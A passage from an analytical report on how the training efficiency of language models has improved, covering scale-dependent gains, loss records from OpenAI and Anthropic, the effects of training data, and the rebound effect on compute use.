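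The high rates should also match direct observations. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency grew 10-fold a year, its methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to believe, since the two models are not that different in design. Karpathy's 2026 run matched GPT-2 with 21 to 44 times fewer operations, a gain of only 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year over seven years.

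The speedrun shows how easily one result can change such a figure. The 6.7-second record used at least 70 times fewer operations than the starting code from two and a half years earlier, which is a reduction of more than 5-fold a year. The n-gram hints alone reduced operations by a factor of about 6.

Slow progress towards GPT-2 and fast progress towards recent models could both be real. Better data may help most with the abilities that newer benchmarks test, and some methods may save more compute in larger runs. Ho thinks both explanations play a part but isn't sure that either can account for the full 10-fold. The evidence strongly supports a fall in required compute of around 2-fold a year for small models and old targets. For recent models, required compute has probably fallen several-fold a year, but nobody has measured the rate well enough to say whether it exceeds the growth of budgets.

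### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside researchers must guess the training compute of most leading models and compare them on benchmarks that soon become too easy, while the companies that train them have better data. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's losses for models going back to GPT-3.5 and wrote that competitors would now see more clearly where the company stood.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, though it appears on the chart.

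According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the change at 4 to 10 times, depending on how the lines are fitted. The range is wide for a slope, but not surprising with 13 models, only some of which came after the break.

The change might also be partly a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects this explains the curve's shape, and that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small. The newsletter's author doubts that this explains the result. A small test set could obscure differences between individual models, but is less likely to create a steady fall across several. A training mix with more code is a bigger worry, because OpenAI tests on its own code.

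GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. The larger GPT-4.5 did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

Pretraining methods can improve while a chart of loss against time stays flat, because a company can use an efficiency gain to reach the same loss with a cheaper model. OpenAI may have done this between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses, which makes them close to a target-matched comparison. If OpenAI published the training compute of both, dividing one by the other would give the compute multiplier. The chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP instead.

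### Reading efficiency from a loss curve

Calculating an efficiency gain from a fall in loss takes two steps. The first is to convert the fall into effective compute, which requires knowing how far the loss was above its floor (the reducible loss). The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154 and tries three values for the reducible loss at the start of the year. The results are only illustrations, because OpenAI hasn't published its own scaling law.

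| Reducible loss at the start | Growth in effective compute if loss falls by 0.022 | If loss falls by 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.2-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.8-fold | 570-fold |

The second step is to divide effective compute into actual compute and better methods. In the middle row, for example, effective compute grows 11-fold. OpenAI could have achieved this with 11 times the compute and unchanged methods, with the same compute and methods 11 times as efficient, or with 4.5 times the compute and methods 2.5 times as efficient. All three would produce the same point on the chart.

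The same formula suggests that the flat years are harder to explain than the fast ones. If the reducible loss was between 0.5 and 1, growing the budget 4.5-fold in a year would by itself have lowered the loss by 0.10 to 0.21. The recent fall of 0.156 is in the middle of that range. The earlier fall of 0.022 is far below it, so OpenAI probably wasn't increasing its pretraining compute at close to the usual rate then. But if the reducible loss was only 0.25, budget growth would have lowered the loss by about 0.05, and the recent fall would be hard to explain without much better methods or data.

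A company with complete records can do both steps. Davidson (2026) illustrates the calculation with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It uses the scaling law for its 2025 methods to calculate that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3-fold. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10-fold yearly gains inside AI companies come from this kind of calculation.

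Such a figure may still include a benefit from the larger budget, because some methods work better at scale. To exclude that benefit, the company would train a model with its 2026 methods but only the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at a fixed budget is 2.5-fold. Davidson wants companies to publish these figures. Without them, outsiders can only argue about which explanation for OpenAI's acceleration is most plausible.

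### Why the loss may have started to fall faster

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI stopped increasing its pretraining runs for a time and then caught up. gw (2026) argues this from public information in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. gw writes that OpenAI was widely understood to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud then appeared around March 2026, close to the break in the trend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which left time for another large training run, as outside estimates say these take three to four months.

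On this account, two causes acted together. OpenAI had spare chips for larger runs, and it had a stock of improvements that it hadn't yet used in a large model. Those improvements are real efficiency gains, but people made them gradually during the flat years. The loss curve shows when OpenAI used them, possibly long after their discovery. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks other explanations should have to improve on it and that METR should have included it. That seems reasonable, because the account explains both the flat stretch and the sudden fall.

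Better data are another possible explanation. In Patel and Han's small runs, better training text contributed more than better models did. Ho also thinks data explain recent gains better than scale-dependent methods do, since capabilities rose without much growth in compute. But data improve gradually, so they don't explain a sharp break unless OpenAI changed its whole training mix at once.

AI systems may also have sped up the research. OpenAI's researchers were using AI heavily by 2026, and any improvements they found this way would appear in later models. AI is less likely to be the main cause of the break, because a model released in March 2026 depended on earlier research. Lorica reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, so even he seems to expect most of this effect to come later. AI-assisted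 research could better explain the latest models than the first ones after the break.

Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 in reply to Pachocki, helps to distinguish between these explanations. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

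The evidence fits a mixture of a large catch-up effect at OpenAI after a pause and a smaller acceleration at both companies from some shared cause, such as more chips, better data or help from AI. A pause at OpenAI alone wouldn't explain the bend in Anthropic's curve, and faster research across the industry alone should have bent both curves by similar amounts. Neither curve shows how much of the shared acceleration is due to efficiency.

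### Why benchmark scores didn't bend as well

Two broad measures of models' abilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a similar index from METR, have no break in early 2026. A break might be expected if OpenAI's pretraining began to improve several times faster, since its models' abilities might then do the same. Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation for the lack of a break in a research note of 5 December 2026, according to Techkoll.

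Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. To solve a hard problem, a model may write thousands of tokens, and it has to use them well by planning, checking its work and correcting mistakes. Kinniment and colleagues think models differ in this skill, and that improving it can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so their scores depend on this skill as well as on token prediction.

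In 2024 and 2025, reinforcement learning taught OpenAI's models to make better use of long answers, which raised their scores while the loss stayed flat. In 2026 the loss fell quickly. If gains from longer answers slowed at about the same time, total capability could have kept rising at a steady rate. Kaplan describes a similar pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities but hardly changed the loss.

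METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, and it reviews notes of this kind less thoroughly than its full reports. The mismatch may also have arisen because the indices are too imprecise to show a break within a few months, or because the loss on OpenAI's code improved more than its models' general abilities. Running the same benchmarks with a strict limit on answer length could test the hypothesis. If Kinniment and colleagues are right, scores under that limit should start to rise faster in early 2026, when the loss began to fall faster, even though scores without the limit did not.

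## Which changes produced the gains, and at what scale

Researchers can test which changes to training lowered the loss by undoing one change and retraining the model. These ablation experiments give more direct evidence than a chart of loss against date, which can't show which changes were responsible. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the source of that gain, but their experiments on small models accounted for only a small part of it. They concluded that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefit grows with training compute.

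### Undoing one change at a time

Gundlach and colleagues swapped one component at a time in their 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, retuned the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Encoding of token order | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44 |
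| Place of normalization, which rescales the numbers in the network | after each block | before each block | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | inverse square root | cosine | under 1.05 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

No single change improved efficiency by as much as a factor of 2. Estimates of progress often multiply such gains together, but here that gave too high a total. One test compared the modern Transformer with a "Retro" version that used the old layer formula, position encoding, normalization and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Another test compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads tokens in order and carries a summary forward. The predicted gain was 21.7 times, and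 the measured gain was 7.9 times. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the same four components, because the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both the prediction and the measurement.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design suit each other, so removing one component from a modern Transformer may exaggerate that component's value. Similarly, putting a Model T engine in a modern car might exaggerate how much engines have improved, because the old engine could perform far worse there than it did in a Model T.

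The size of the shortfall depends on the method of measurement. The factors of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs gave 2.7 for the modern Transformer over the Retro one and 5.9 over the LSTM. By the individual-run figures, the four components fall only a little short of the predicted 3.55. The size of the overlap between gains is therefore less certain than its existence.

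Other changes were hard to test in such a small model, so the researchers used estimates from earlier work: factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a small-model total of about 76, and 22,000 is about 290 times that.

### Why unequal exponents make the multiplier grow

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by training each kind of network at about a dozen sizes or more. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind and fitted a power law to the reducible loss, assuming an irreducible loss of 1.9. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

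The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM should increase with the budget. The size of that increase can be calculated from the formula for the multiplier.

Suppose the old method has exponent a_old and constant K_old, and the new one has a_new and K_new. With compute C, the old method reaches a reducible loss of K_old × C^−a_old. The new method reaches the same loss with a different budget C′, where

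K_new × C′^−a_new = K_old × C^−a_old

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (K_new / K_old)^(1/a_new) × C^(a_old/a_new)

The multiplier f(C) is C divided by C′, so

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

If the two exponents are equal, C has a power of zero and the multiplier is the same at every budget. If the new method's exponent is larger, the multiplier grows with the budget. For LSTMs and Transformers, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so ten times the compute nearly doubles the multiplier.

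According to the fitted curves, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At a loss of 2.5, the LSTM needs about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the Transformer about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. If the LSTM's compute were 10,000 times larger, or 10²² FLOP, the ratio would grow by a factor of 10,000^0.28, or about 13, to roughly 380.

The multiplier is ten times larger if the 10²² FLOP is the Transformer's budget instead. It then grows as that budget to the power a_new/a_old − 1, or about 0.39. Raising the budget from 3.4 × 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP increases the multiplier about 130-fold, to roughly 3,800. Gundlach and colleagues appear to have assigned the stated budget to the newer method in their published totals.

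### Two changes account for most of the total

Gundlach and colleagues got their total gain of 3,360-fold by extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Their earlier abstract gave 6,930-fold, which the latest version replaces. The gains multiply, so the table compares their contributions by their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, in logarithms |
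|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that the researchers attribute to scale-dependent changes. The remaining 12% comes from changes they treat as giving the same gain at every budget. This simplification matters somewhat because the exponents of the Retro and modern Transformers differ by 0.004, which over seven orders of magnitude would roughly double the gain from the newer components. That is the main reason the worked example gives a larger figure for a modern Transformer than the table implies.

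The second row comes from a calculation, with no new training runs. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. Their equation gives a multiplier of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 1.1 at 10¹⁸, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. Kaplan's rule happens to agree closely with Hoffmann's at about the budgets that Kaplan's group could test, so the mistake wasted little compute until developers trained much larger models. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is unknown for many models.

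The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements or a slightly different LSTM exponent could explain the difference.

### The yearly rate depends on the old method

Suppose a developer trains a modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts layers every year, raising the compute budget about fourfold each time without changing the method. The compute multiplier relative to LSTMs still grows by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because each larger run gains more from the difference in scaling exponents. If the baseline is instead a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the multiplier stays at 2.

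A statement that training efficiency improves threefold a year is incomplete without the old method, the performance target, the budget, and whether the budget grew during the period. If the figure comes from comparing ever-larger Transformers with LSTMs, it doesn't imply that next year's model will need a third of this year's compute, or that there will be any saving over current methods.

Gains that grow with scale may explain some of the fast progress in historical estimates. Steven Byrnes argues this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* with an example where the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because budgets grow. A trend fitted over those years could show a tenfold algorithmic improvement even though nobody had improved the algorithms. A commenter replied that the published fit should in principle be able to separate the two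 effects, but acknowledged that its results are very noisy.

Holding the training budget fixed separates efficiency gains from the effect of increasing scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* did this using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 along the historical path of rising budgets, but about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the gain at that constant budget came from the switch to Transformers. For smaller runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade in which Moore's law would have made hardware 32 times as efficient.

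Forecasts of AI progress often use a single number for efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how AI systems might speed up AI research. It illustrates algorithmic efficiency with the roughly 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, and notes that a fuller account would include how efficiency gains depend on scale. A gain measured at GPT-2's loss may not hold for a model with millions of times the budget.

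### Mixture-of-experts gains also grow

The zero growth rate against dense Transformers depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient. Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) and found that this advantage grows with the compute budget. They tuned the settings and the split of compute separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models.

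A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. At a fixed compute budget, loss kept falling as the share of experts in use shrank to 0.8%, the lowest share tested. Tian and colleagues fitted a formula to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and used it to predict that, at 10²² FLOP, a model using about 3% of its experts would be more than 7 times as efficient as a dense model.

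To test the prediction, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model used about a seventh of the compute, finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks. Its training run used about 17 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the formula, so the formula held far outside its original range.

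If this result is general, the example's series of models would also show some growth when measured against dense Transformers. It would still show none against a mixture-of-experts model with the same design, so the argument about reference methods still holds. But the 3,360-fold total may be too low, and more than 88% of it may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer ways of increasing the number of experts could be scale-dependent, but these fall outside the period they studied.

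*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute and estimates the efficiency gain shared across developers at only 7.5-fold. It finds that technical progress has had its largest effects below the frontier, although methods whose benefit grows with scale should help the largest models most. This may be because small models benefit from distillation and from other developers' published work. It also finds that developers can differ up to 61-fold in the compute they need for the same capability, so an average across developers hides large differences.

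### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND estimate, and the 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. He points out that the way the gains depend on scale could change beyond the measured range. Even the 29-fold advantage probably relies on extending the LSTM curve, because an LSTM would need about ten times the compute of the largest run to reach that loss.

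The error in each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, but this counts only the scatter of the points around the line. It leaves out errors from poor tuning, which are a risk for the LSTM because many researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and few have done the same for LSTMs. If the LSTM's settings got worse as it grew, its exponent would come out too low, and the fits would overstate how fast the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Kaplan's group made a similar mistake when they used settings that suited large models and distorted the results for small ones.

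Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTM settings and found that two-layer models did worse than one-layer ones, and that switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. However, they used a plain LSTM without later refinements and looked back only 32 tokens at a time when training it. They accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

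Outside evidence suggests that the Transformer's gain was large, but its size is uncertain. The fitted curves imply about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues put the gain at 7.2-fold in March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues, however, attribute an estimate of 60-fold to the same study, and cite another of 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. It seems safe to say that the Transformer was the largest single improvement of the period and that its advantage grew with scale over the range tested. The figure of 352 for 2023 is much less secure and could be several times too high or too low.

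The experiments also can't measure the contribution of better training data, because every model trained on the same collection of web text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most historical web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, while the claimed gain for a newer one was a factor of 10.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Patel and Han tested the effect of training data directly. They chose seven published model recipes (architecture, optimizer and training settings), from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and some of them at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every run used the same tokenizer, and for each combination they searched for the best split of compute between model size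 and data.

In a target-matched comparison of benchmark scores at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0-fold and the newer recipe 3.7-fold.

Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. But when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the data together, they measured only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The lower figure is the better estimate of the combined gain because it comes from a direct comparison. It also suggests that improvements in data and models overlap, as the Transformer components did. Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, since adding a data effect and a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. That analysis covers the 49 combinations at the lower budget, with only one run each, so it can't settle how the gains combine at 10¹⁹.

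The 3.7-fold gain from models leaves out the switch to the Transformer and the better split of compute, which account for most of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and every recipe used its own best split. Gundlach and colleagues found that the remaining kinds of change were worth 1.33-fold or 2.7-fold, depending on the measurement. The two studies therefore agree fairly well that changes to the Transformer since its early years have cut the compute needed in small runs only a few-fold.

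Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little, because much of it made larger budgets usable. As models and clusters grow, updates become unstable, memory runs out and some steps become too slow. Researchers have to remove each obstacle before anyone can use more compute. Patel and Han encountered a small example themselves when their version of GPT-3's recipe became unstable on one of the text collections.

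They list other limits too. They tuned mainly the learning rate, and a different choice of recipe or collection for a given year could change the result noticeably. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which put the Pile at a disadvantage because it includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, and it did worse than the older OpenWebText. They didn't test synthetic data or text written by paid experts, so the study covers only better selection from the public web.

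### Better filtering may matter less in large runs

Patel and Han also expect the gain from data to shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, so it learns more from carefully chosen text, while a large model can make use of poorer text and may have too little to train on after strict filtering. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so even a dataset as small as OpenWebText, with about 9 billion, is large enough, but a frontier model would have to repeat it thousands of times.

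In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the effect of filtering training data. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, often with many passes through the text.

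The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute, but at high compute it gave the best results for models with at least 330 million parameters. Larger models reached this crossover sooner. Adding documents with their words in random order even lowered a large model's loss after enough training. A scrambled document about France still contains "France" and "Paris" together, so a large enough model can learn something from it.

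Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a full, unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is nearly 50,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so filtering should remain useful for some time. But the 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP is a poor guide to the gain from the same filtering in a frontier run, which may be much smaller.

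### The wider case for data

Before anyone had run a test like Patel and Han's, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data had driven most of the recent progress. He proposed a similar experiment and expected most of the gain to come from the datasets. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which is far better than Meta's Llama 2 although its architecture and training setup are almost identical. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data to AI companies, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

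Millidge describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes", and the Qwen3 example doesn't isolate data quality, because Qwen3 also trained on more text. He compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Developers increasingly train on material that resembles the tests, such as synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 may still be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. If he is right, part of the gain from data comes from training on text that better matches the tests, and that part would shrink if researchers chose different tests.

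Byrnes also gives data an important role. He sorts progress in language models into five kinds, though he says he wrote the breakdown quickly and isn't an expert.

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | architecture, optimizer | under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself |
| Handling longer texts | forms of attention that need less memory | important, but no figure |
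| Faster code for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower precision | perhaps 20-fold over careless early code, with a ceiling |
| Data | expert-written text, distillation | important for benchmarks, but no general figure |
| New kinds of training and use | reinforcement learning, long reasoning | hard to express as efficiency |

The estimate in the first row is about 30% a year. It draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues but allows for larger gains from mixture-of-experts models and from methods they didn't test. Byrnes also suspects errors in their accounting. The version he read explained nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain without including methods for longer texts, which he thinks should explain some of it. The latest version leaves more of the gain unexplained, so this objection is now weaker. He also disputes the tokenizer estimate because he thinks it compares good practice with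 an unusually bad choice. A different tokenizer estimate wouldn't change Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold total, which excludes tokenizers.

Most of the disagreement about data comes from studying different periods and measuring different things. Gundlach and colleagues cover 2012 to 2023 and measure loss on a fixed kind of text, which better training data may improve only slightly. Millidge considers more recent models and their benchmark scores, which data chosen for the task can improve a great deal. The Transformer could have produced most of the improvement in loss up to 2023, and better data could have produced most of the improvement in benchmark scores since then. Nobody has yet tested this by training combinations of recipes and datasets at a large enough budget.

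### What a match at a small budget predicts

A fair test at one budget shows what a method saves at that budget and probably at similar ones, but not how f(C) changes with scale. Testing at two budgets gives only a rough estimate of the slope. Suppose a multiplier is 1.4 at both 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and each measurement has an independent error of 5%. The slope could then be off by about 7% for every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that error alone means the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.0, so the method might save nothing or half the compute. If the two tests are at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ instead, the range narrows to about 1.2 to 1.7. Spreading the tests over a wide range of budgets therefore helps more than adding runs close together, though neither helps if the curves bend later.

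Small runs are more reliable for choosing between options than for predicting the size of a gain. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on 25 text collections. In about 80% of pairwise comparisons, the collection that was better at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion. The small models needed about a fortieth of the compute. Eight methods that extrapolated a scaling law from several sizes did no better than this ranking for the same compute.

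The settings of the small runs also affect the ranking. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 runs, found that training small models at standard learning rates often produced poor rankings of data collections. Choosing data from those rankings could raise a large model's loss by more than 0.25. When the small models were trained at much lower learning rates, the correlation between the small-model and large-model rankings rose above 0.92.

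A failure at a small budget is weak evidence against a method. The fitted curves for LSTMs and Transformers, when extended to smaller budgets, cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can perform in about a hundredth of a second. A comparison at that size would have found no advantage for the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may even do worse than existing ones in small runs but better in large ones, so researchers without much compute could reject them.

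Some scale-dependent methods are still within a small group's reach. Barnett estimates that the original Transformer experiments took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s at 50% utilization could now perform that much computation in under three hours. The Transformer's advantage was already large at that budget. A group with that much compute can find such a method and show that its advantage is growing with scale, but it would need larger runs to learn whether the growth continues.

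## Whether efficiency saves compute, and who gains from it

If a new method needs a third of the compute, using it to repeat an old training run saves two-thirds of the compute. Whether total compute use falls depends on what people do with the savings. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power made it worth running more engines. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect.

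### When a saving leads to more use

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed to train a model to a third, and the price falls by the same factor. People then train 3^ε times as many models, each with a third as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of 3^(ε − 1).

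| Elasticity ε | Number of models | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.33× |
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 0.58× |
| 1 | 3× | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 5.2× | 1.7× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the industry saves 42% of its compute instead of 67%. Above 1, it uses more than before.

Developers can also spend the saving on a better model instead of more models. Suppose a model's value is proportional to its effective compute raised to a power b, where b is between 0 and 1. A developer who weighs that value against the cost of chips will choose a budget proportional to m^(b/(1 − b)), where m is the compute multiplier. With b = 0.5, a multiplier of 3 triples the best budget, and with b = 0.2 it raises the best budget by about 30%. If value rises only with the logarithm of effective compute, the best budget doesn't change. The best budget falls if performance beyond some point is worth nothing to the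 developer.

Investors seemed to expect spending on compute to fall when DeepSeek's low reported training costs helped push Nvidia's share price down about 17% in a day in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* (2025) disputes this, arguing that better methods make each chip more productive and so give companies more reason to buy chips.

Spending since then fits that argument. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $230 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend over $600 billion that year, much of it on data centres. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and that their consumption had grown by about 12% a year since 2017.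 But these figures don't show that efficiency caused the growth. Competition and new uses for AI would have raised spending anyway, and data centres also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

The compute used in individual training runs may be growing more slowly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of them had advanced the frontier. The 10²⁶ figure is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, whereas growth of 4.5-fold a year since GPT-4's release would have multiplied compute budgets by well over a hundred. The figure includes training after pretraining, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply there points out that the largest models may have used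 more, since McCandlish said only "most". The disclosure also doesn't show how much compute Anthropic uses in total, since a company can use the chips it saves on one run for experiments or for serving customers.

### When total use would fall

Defenders of efficiency can reply that a fixed task still gets cheaper. A student who wants a model as good as GPT-2 can now train one for $73 instead of $43,000, and doesn't have to spend the difference on more compute. If people do use the savings to train more or better models, which is the rebound effect, they still benefit from those models.

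Total compute use falls only if demand responds weakly to price and grows slowly for other reasons. If other causes multiply demand by g each year, and the compute needed for a given result falls f-fold, total use changes by a factor of g × f^(ε − 1), where ε is the size of the price elasticity of demand. With g = 2 and ε = 0.5, a threefold efficiency gain in a year still leaves total use 15% higher, and efficiency would have to improve more than fourfold a year for total use to fall.

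Before the AI boom, efficiency gains in data centres almost offset the effect of rapid growth in computing on their electricity use. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, found that computing in data centres rose about 550% between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose only 6%. Much of that efficiency came from hardware and better-run buildings rather than algorithms.

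A limit on quality could have a similar effect. If developers agreed not to train below a certain loss, a better method would let them reach that limit with less compute, though they could still use the saved compute for reinforcement learning. When chips are scarce and all in use, efficiency increases what people get from them, but total compute use is still set by how many chips the factories can supply.

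### Who can train a model, and who gets there first

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects that a gain in efficiency has at the same time. The access effect lets more groups reach a given capability, while the performance effect lets the developers with the largest budgets reach new capabilities first. A small group therefore follows some years behind, and the delay depends on how fast the required compute falls.

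If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year and the price per operation falls by a factor of 1.4, a group with a thousandth of the leading developer's budget can match one of the leader's models after ln 1000 / ln(1.4g) years. That is 6.7 years if g is 2, 4.8 if it is 3 and 2.6 if it is 10. The wait is longer if the leader's budget grows. If g is 3 and the leader uses 4.5 times as many operations each year, the group would match a model the leader trains two years from now 6.4 years after that model is trained.

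These waits hold only if the small group can use the best methods, which companies often keep secret. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. A secret efficiency gain widens the gap until others rediscover it or it leaks.

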